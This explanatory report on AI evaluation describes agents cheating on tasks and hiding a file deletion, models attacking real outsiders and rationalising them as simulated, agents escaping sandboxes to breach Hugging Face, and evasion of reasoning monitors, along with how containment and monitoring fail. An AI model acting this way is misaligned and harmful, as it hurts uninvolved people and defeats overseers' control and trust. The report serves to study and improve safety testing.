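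Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one run Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

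These rates can't be used to correct a score on another test. A model that cheats in 19% of Gray Swan's runs might cheat in hardly any runs of a well-built biology test, or in most runs of a badly built coding test. But a high rate is a good reason to read the records of that model's successes before accepting them.

### What testers can observe of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers usually look for it in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. They count how often the model writes that it may be in a test. They can also ask it afterwards what the task was for.

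The two methods can give very different answers. In AISI tests of whether models would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise, only 2% of the reasoning records from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be an alignment test. (*Alignment* is whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people set for it.) When testers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of the model's answers identified it as an alignment test. The model may have suspected this earlier without writing it down, or the question may have led it to work out something it hadn't considered during the task. The true rate of awareness during the task could therefore be well above 2%, but neither figure establishes it.

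A model saying it suspects a test is also an imperfect sign, because models sometimes say this when nobody is testing them. AISI's researchers cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation during real work inside the company. A model can also mention a test without this affecting what it does next.

A model may behave worse in a test than in real use if it thinks that the computers and people around it are simulated, because it concludes that nobody will get hurt. The test would then overstate the risk. If the model thinks that someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than in real use, which would make the test understate the risk. Both suspicions can occur in the same run.

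Two tests of whether models exceed their authorisation ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, which set difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed that the target didn't exist, but the attacks still broke its instructions.

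Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, and six days later added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable,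 since a model that recognises more tests but behaves no better in them could have become worse when it doesn't recognise a test. Its behaviour in those cases could also have stayed the same, if awareness has little effect on what this model does. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's very low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 attack

During a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model had written that this person was a simulated "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, introduces a study of why this happened. If the model had simply mistaken a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

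For the full study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work so far, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the responses of websites and tools so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

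Once about four clarifications had been added, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as continuing it. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. So the model was processing the summary, and an explicit ban usually stopped the attack, but the information that the victim was real did not.

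Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was fake. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as bait, although many real programmers keep such a file. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. This explanation is a guess, because they had no access to the training process.

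If they are right, "this is only a simulation" can be an excuse as well as a sign that the model has recognised a simulation. In that case, a tester who discounts bad behaviour whenever the model outputs this claim will discard real evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. The original incident supports their recommendation, because Mythos 5 produced the same claim while it was attacking a real person.

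The replays were limited because they were simulations. If a model detected this, its claim that nobody was at risk could have been correct, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results. They also put the corrections in the model's own notes, and an instruction from a user might have had more effect.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. They gave each model a hacking exercise with a stated target and notes on earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the explanation they usually gave in their reasoning when they did not.

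| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
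| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low attack rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so it might attack if the obstacles were lower. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each more capable release.

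Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less in tests. Anthropic may have improved their alignment, so that they would also leave outsiders alone in real use, or the models may have become better at recognising alignment tests and behave well when they do. The newer models suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5, both in their reasoning and when asked, so we can't tell from the attack rates alone which explanation is right. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

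A natural check is to count only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. Suppose a newer model did 300 runs, voiced suspicion of a test in 180 of them and attacked in none. The absence of attacks in the other 120 would suggest a true attack rate below about 2.5% when the model is unaware of being tested. But this works only if the model always voices its suspicions, and Mythos 5's 2% and 45% are a reason not to assume that it does. More realistic simulations would help because they would contain fewer signs of a test for the model to recognise.

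Until someone separates the two explanations, Mythos 5's high rate is stronger evidence than Opus 5.5's rate of zero, because Mythos 5 rarely wrote that it suspected an alignment test and had already attacked a real person. Opus 5.5's result is encouraging, but it mainly shows how the model behaves in situations it may recognise as tests.

### Why ability tests suffer less

Evaluation awareness is a much bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do, because a model that recognises an ability test might deliberately underperform.

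Awareness of being tested can also raise an ability score a little. In the replay study, one of Mythos 5's arguments was that an exercise must have a reliable way in, since somebody designed it to be solvable. This assumption is a good reason to keep looking after many failures, whereas an attacker facing a real network can't know whether there is anything to find.

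## Testing realistically with limited time, access and containment

Evaluators could fix many faults in their tests with more runs, newer questions and more realistic simulations, but they often lack the time, money and access to the model that these require. Realism can also be dangerous, because an agent with an attacker's tools may use them on people outside the test.

### Days to test, through a shared connection

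Some testers now have only days, down from weeks, to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testing groups often share one connection to the developer's servers, and the developer caps how much they can use it.

Suppose the cap is 2 million tokens a minute, and an evaluator wants ten runs of each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. Those 50 billion tokens would take about 17 days. In five days the evaluator could finish 288 of the 1,000 runs, or 96 if three groups shared the cap equally. Evaluators usually respond by cutting the token budget or the number of runs. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops testing where the estimate is already precise and continues where it is uncertain. This saves some runs, but not enough to fit a test of this size into five days.

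At AISI's average of about $10 per run, those 1,000 runs would cost $10,000. Harder tests can cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once somebody published it. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper for the tester but would shift the risk to whoever runs the software.

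Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because developers give them access voluntarily. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and connections are limited. A tester who hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften a harsh finding, which would make models look safer than they are, though nobody knows how often this happens. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without explaining what that means in practice.

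Governments can also restrict access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release but reversed that decision in October.

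### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and turned off some safeguards.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first warnings had come during training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent was given a task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get out through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were using that service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym, the test of turning software flaws into attacks, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The package service went down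 on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

They went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, ran code on 41 server processes, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, calling the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

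CSIS criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate weaknesses after the July outage and carrying on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signs.

Evaluators need to set hard tasks and let agents work for a long time to find the limit of a model's ability, but here both made the agents more likely to break out. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they could work.

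### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models, with their developers' cyber filters switched off, tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, using fake identities to press the maintainer to accept its malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

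Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs with that model. That rate is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused.

AISI identified several causes. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, although in other runs agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI's (2026) post on outside testing, the prompt did name the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

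AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for roughly two months. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, finer controls limit what agents can reach, and live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. When designing tests, staff now also check that the intended solution works and limit in advance the damage an agent could do if it ignored its instructions.

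In a third kind of failure, the testing environment accidentally connects a model to real systems. At the security company Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Accidental connections in testing environments also let models from Anthropic and Meta reach real systems, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told the journal that there may be victims nobody knows about.

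### How containment changes the score

A sealed test usually understates what an attacker could do with the model, because outside the test an agent can look up documentation, download tools and write to a company's employees. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, therefore argues that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. CSIS, by contrast, argues that safe tests can't fully reproduce real conditions and, after these failures, shouldn't try to, so evaluators should disclose what the tests leave out. Lahav is right that a test without online tools can miss a real ability, but evaluators can measure most hacking skills against systems they own, and learning more about a model's ability rarely justifies attacking someone else's.

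Live monitoring also affects the score, because a run that a monitor stops has no result. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, 45 fail and a monitor stops the other 15. The true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%, and it is better to report that range than a single figure. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives 40%. Leaving them out gives 47%, but that assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. They might not have, because OpenAI's experience suggests that agents tend to probe their surroundings when they are stuck.

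Testers can also run the model with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI found that this could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But it changes what the test measures, since a criminal with the model's weights wouldn't use OpenAI's instructions. The customer setup might also make the agent too cautious to finish permitted steps. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The replays of the Mythos 5 attack support that warning, since a few runs continued even under an explicit ban.

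An agent can also recognise that its environment is artificial. In an AISI sandbox experiment, an agent identified the institute by name and worked out that it was probably being evaluated. Removing the ordinary clutter of the internet may make a test even easier to recognise.

### Getting some realism back

**Simulated networks** let agents attack realistic systems that the tester owns. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that ordinary hacking puzzles are too simple and rarely include defenders. AISI's practice networks have varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. A tester could add a copy of a software-sharing site with simulated maintainers to see whether an agent tries to deceive them, without putting real people at risk. These networks are expensive to build, and models quickly become able to beat them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest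 AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built by December 2026.

**Staged access** means testing a model first with no connection, then with stored copies of web pages, then with a short list of approved sites, and comparing its scores. If it solves 30% of tasks offline, 44% with stored pages and 45% with approved sites, live access adds little and the tester has no good reason to go further. If the score jumps at the last stage, the tester knows that the sealed test was missing live access to those sites. Each stage needs its own protection, because agents can escape through limited access too. The package service at OpenAI was meant to keep agents off the public internet, but they got out through it.

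**Human approval** works only for a small number of steps. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, which took place largely over one weekend. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take a person about 140 hours. Testers could instead require approval for the few kinds of action that affect outsiders, such as creating an account, sending a message or using a password found online. A second model could screen the rest. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Before resuming outside cyber tests, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

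Every blocked or refused step leaves a gap in the result. A tester can fill some of these gaps by repeating the step in a simulation, for example by giving the agent a fake account on a copy of the real website.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testers should examine models during training and not just before release, because "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." The Hugging Face case strongly supports his argument. Agents were looking for ways out in May, and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so a test just before release would not have covered it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also concludes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

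There are serious practical objections to testing models during training. Training produces a long series of checkpoints, and the developer may replace one before a two-week test of it is finished. Testers who lack the time to test one version before release would have even less time for each version if they had to test ten. Developers guard unfinished models closely, and every outside connection gives thieves another possible way to steal them. More tests with safeguards off would also create more chances for the kind of incident Hobbhahn wants to prevent.

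Some of this work doesn't require new attacks. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the research model, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased in at least one of them. Outside reviewers could read such records during training without running the model. They could save their own tests for a few checkpoints where automatic checks that take little compute show a large change.

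OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. The alert of 27 June also came well before the breach, and staff let the run continue. Chan thinks that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter than its makers.

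### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews, reports that the requests concern the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

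On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month, but the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

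It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that they fall under its exemption for research. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The argument therefore fits OpenAI's research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Even for the research model, the exemption would depend on whether a test that accidentally reached real companies counts as real-world testing. If the exemption applies, developers could run their riskiest experiments outside the Act before release. If it doesn't, they will have a stronger reason to contain their tests, and perhaps to run fewer of them.

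## Measuring how much the model helps people

Even a realistic test of a model working alone leaves out the person who would use it. A novice may ask the wrong question, disbelieve a correct answer or make mistakes in the laboratory while following a good plan. Researchers measure how much a model helps by running an *uplift trial*. They give some people the model, give similar people only the resources they would otherwise have, and compare how well the two groups do.

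### How an uplift trial works

The participants stand in for the actor in the threat model. Researchers worried about novices recruit people with little or no laboratory experience, often students. Participants never match the actor exactly. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone determined to kill people, but may also be more able. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance.

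The comparison group can normally use the internet, because the trial is meant to measure what the model adds to it. Researchers have to block this group's access to chatbots and to the AI-written answers that search engines now show.

The task has to be harmless but should require the same skills as the dangerous work. In some trials, participants answer questions or write a plan, and researchers grade the result. In others, participants work in a laboratory, which takes far longer but also tests their manual skill.

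Researchers should decide in advance what counts as success and register that decision publicly. If they compare two groups on twenty unrelated measures, they can expect about one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even if the model has no effect. The people who judge the results should not know which group each one came from.

There are several ways to express uplift, and they can give very different impressions. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and the success rate is 3 times as high. The *odds* of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, rise from 0.11 to 0.43, which is an odds ratio of 3.9. A rise from 50% to 80% gives a similar odds ratio of 4, but the success rate is only 1.6 times as high. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates therefore overstates the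 uplift, most of all when success is common.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials.

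After four hours of training in how to use AI, 76 people were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help someone who had bypassed those classifiers. Participants received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included items of no use for the tasks.

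Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged the samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled them before handing them over. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. They lowered the success threshold for one core task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

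Active Site published these success rates, with the rates for the full core sequence coming from Hong and colleagues:

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
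| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome: 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the group with models would have reversed it.

If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the three rates would predict that about 2% of the group with models and 1% of the internet group would complete the sequence. The actual rates were several times higher. One reason is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Another is probably that the same few able people did well at every task. If one or two of them were assigned to one group by chance, that alone could determine which group had the higher completion rate.

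The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where the success rate was 14 percentage points higher in the group with models. This difference just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without, which was a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable, because having a model may have affected who kept attending. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

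Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They designed this analysis in response to the low completion rates, so it is better read as an estimate than as a test of whether AI helps.

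People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the internet group got that far. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step has already completed the fourth. But getting further could matter in a threat model where the attacker has no deadline, since someone who is two steps from the end after eight weeks might finish in twelve. The trial can't show whether the internet group would have caught up in the same time.

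The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### What a trial of this size can detect

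A trial's *power* is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The formula for comparing two versions of a model works here too, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20%, the trial needed (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.2216 / 0.0180, or about 76 people in each group. It had almost exactly that many, so it could reliably detect an improvement only if the model at least tripled the success rate.

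Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. To detect a doubling of the success rate itself with 80% power, they would have needed about 250 people in each group.

The study had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they, or the experts who forecast the result, had expected.

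The result is still good evidence against a very large effect. If the models had raised the completion rate to 30%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the increase only about 1% of the time. But the result is poor evidence against the models doubling the number of novices who can do the work. "No significant uplift" describes the result accurately, but a reader could easily take it to mean "no uplift".

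Smaller trials provide even less evidence. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten novices a routine genetic-engineering task, some with AI and some without, and found a slight advantage for AI that was not significant. Suppose a trial has five people in each group, and all five succeed with AI but only two without it. Even that difference would arise by chance about 8% of the time if AI had no effect.

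### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The result had two common explanations. One was that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better models may not help novices much more. The other was that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, which would mean the result was already out of date when it appeared.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND went back through the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the 77 people with models to find out which explanation fitted better (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on the DNA task because its first part needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, and then a suitable method for joining them.

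In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people requested any materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if 44 people had known what to do and failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had actually used in their last attempt, the numbers changed:

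| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| In the group with models | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 people who started had no chance of succeeding, however good their manual skills. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding. The transcripts also showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Much of the failure that looked like a lack of manual skill therefore came from a mistake made before the lab work began.

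Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also respond much better to badly written prompts, which novices often write. The researchers suggest that a new trial could show greater uplift.

It might, but the reanalysis doesn't show that it would find a large one. The 41% is a maximum, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, who might have failed in the lab anyway. If all 60 had received and followed the right advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the group, against 18% in the internet group. Even under these generous assumptions, the success rate would less than double, and a trial of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding the difference significant. The 41% also covers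 only one of the three tasks. Someone who assembles the DNA correctly still has to produce the virus, which 82% of the group with models did not do.

Uplift also depends on how well the comparison group does, but the notebooks that Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded came from the group with models. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but they used the looser standard that the reanalysis corrected. If the internet group made as many wrong choices as the group with models, the 2025 models added little at this step, and a model that gave correct advice could add a lot. If the internet group made fewer, the 2025 models made people's choices worse, and part of the gain from a better model would only restore what people could do without one.

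There is also evidence that 2026 models still give poor guidance on harder laboratory problems. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to do so. Unlike an expert, a novice usually couldn't supply that hint. However, these were research decisions, which are harder than following an established procedure.

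Researchers still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports this view. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves in a few weeks. The low success rates on the other two core tasks are evidence against it, although wrong advice now explains part of one of those low rates.

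### Trials on paper

People seem to gain much more from AI when the task is to answer questions or write a plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The study used models from about the same period as the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4.

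Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI.

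The novices often did worse than a model alone. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25% with models, while the best model scored 49% by itself. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when two models gave conflicting answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But a novice can't know beforehand which model is best, or which of its answers to trust.

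Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from the test posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that a person and a model do better together than the model alone.

On one long virology task, models gave no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, so much of the searching that a model could have helped with was already done. Uplift depends on what the comparison group has, and a model adds less for someone who already has the right paper.

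The study's size also calls for some caution. It had 57 participants, but only ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability, but it doesn't make ten people representative of novices in general. Some participants also had experience in prompting or testing AI.

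The UK AI Security Institute also found a large effect on a written task. In its study, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those with only the internet. How many more people would succeed depends on the success rate without AI. The same increase in odds would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, and a 50% rate to 82%.

In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave planning tasks to people with PhD-level training in biology. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This is the best evidence here that a 2026 model helps experts, but it covers only the plans they can write. Because the scores are averages on a grading scale, they don't show how many people could have carried out a plan. A plan that scores 0.64 may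 also fail as completely as one that scores 0.37 if both contain a fatal error.

### Why the results differ

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims those measurements support. Asking both questions about these trials removes much of the apparent conflict.

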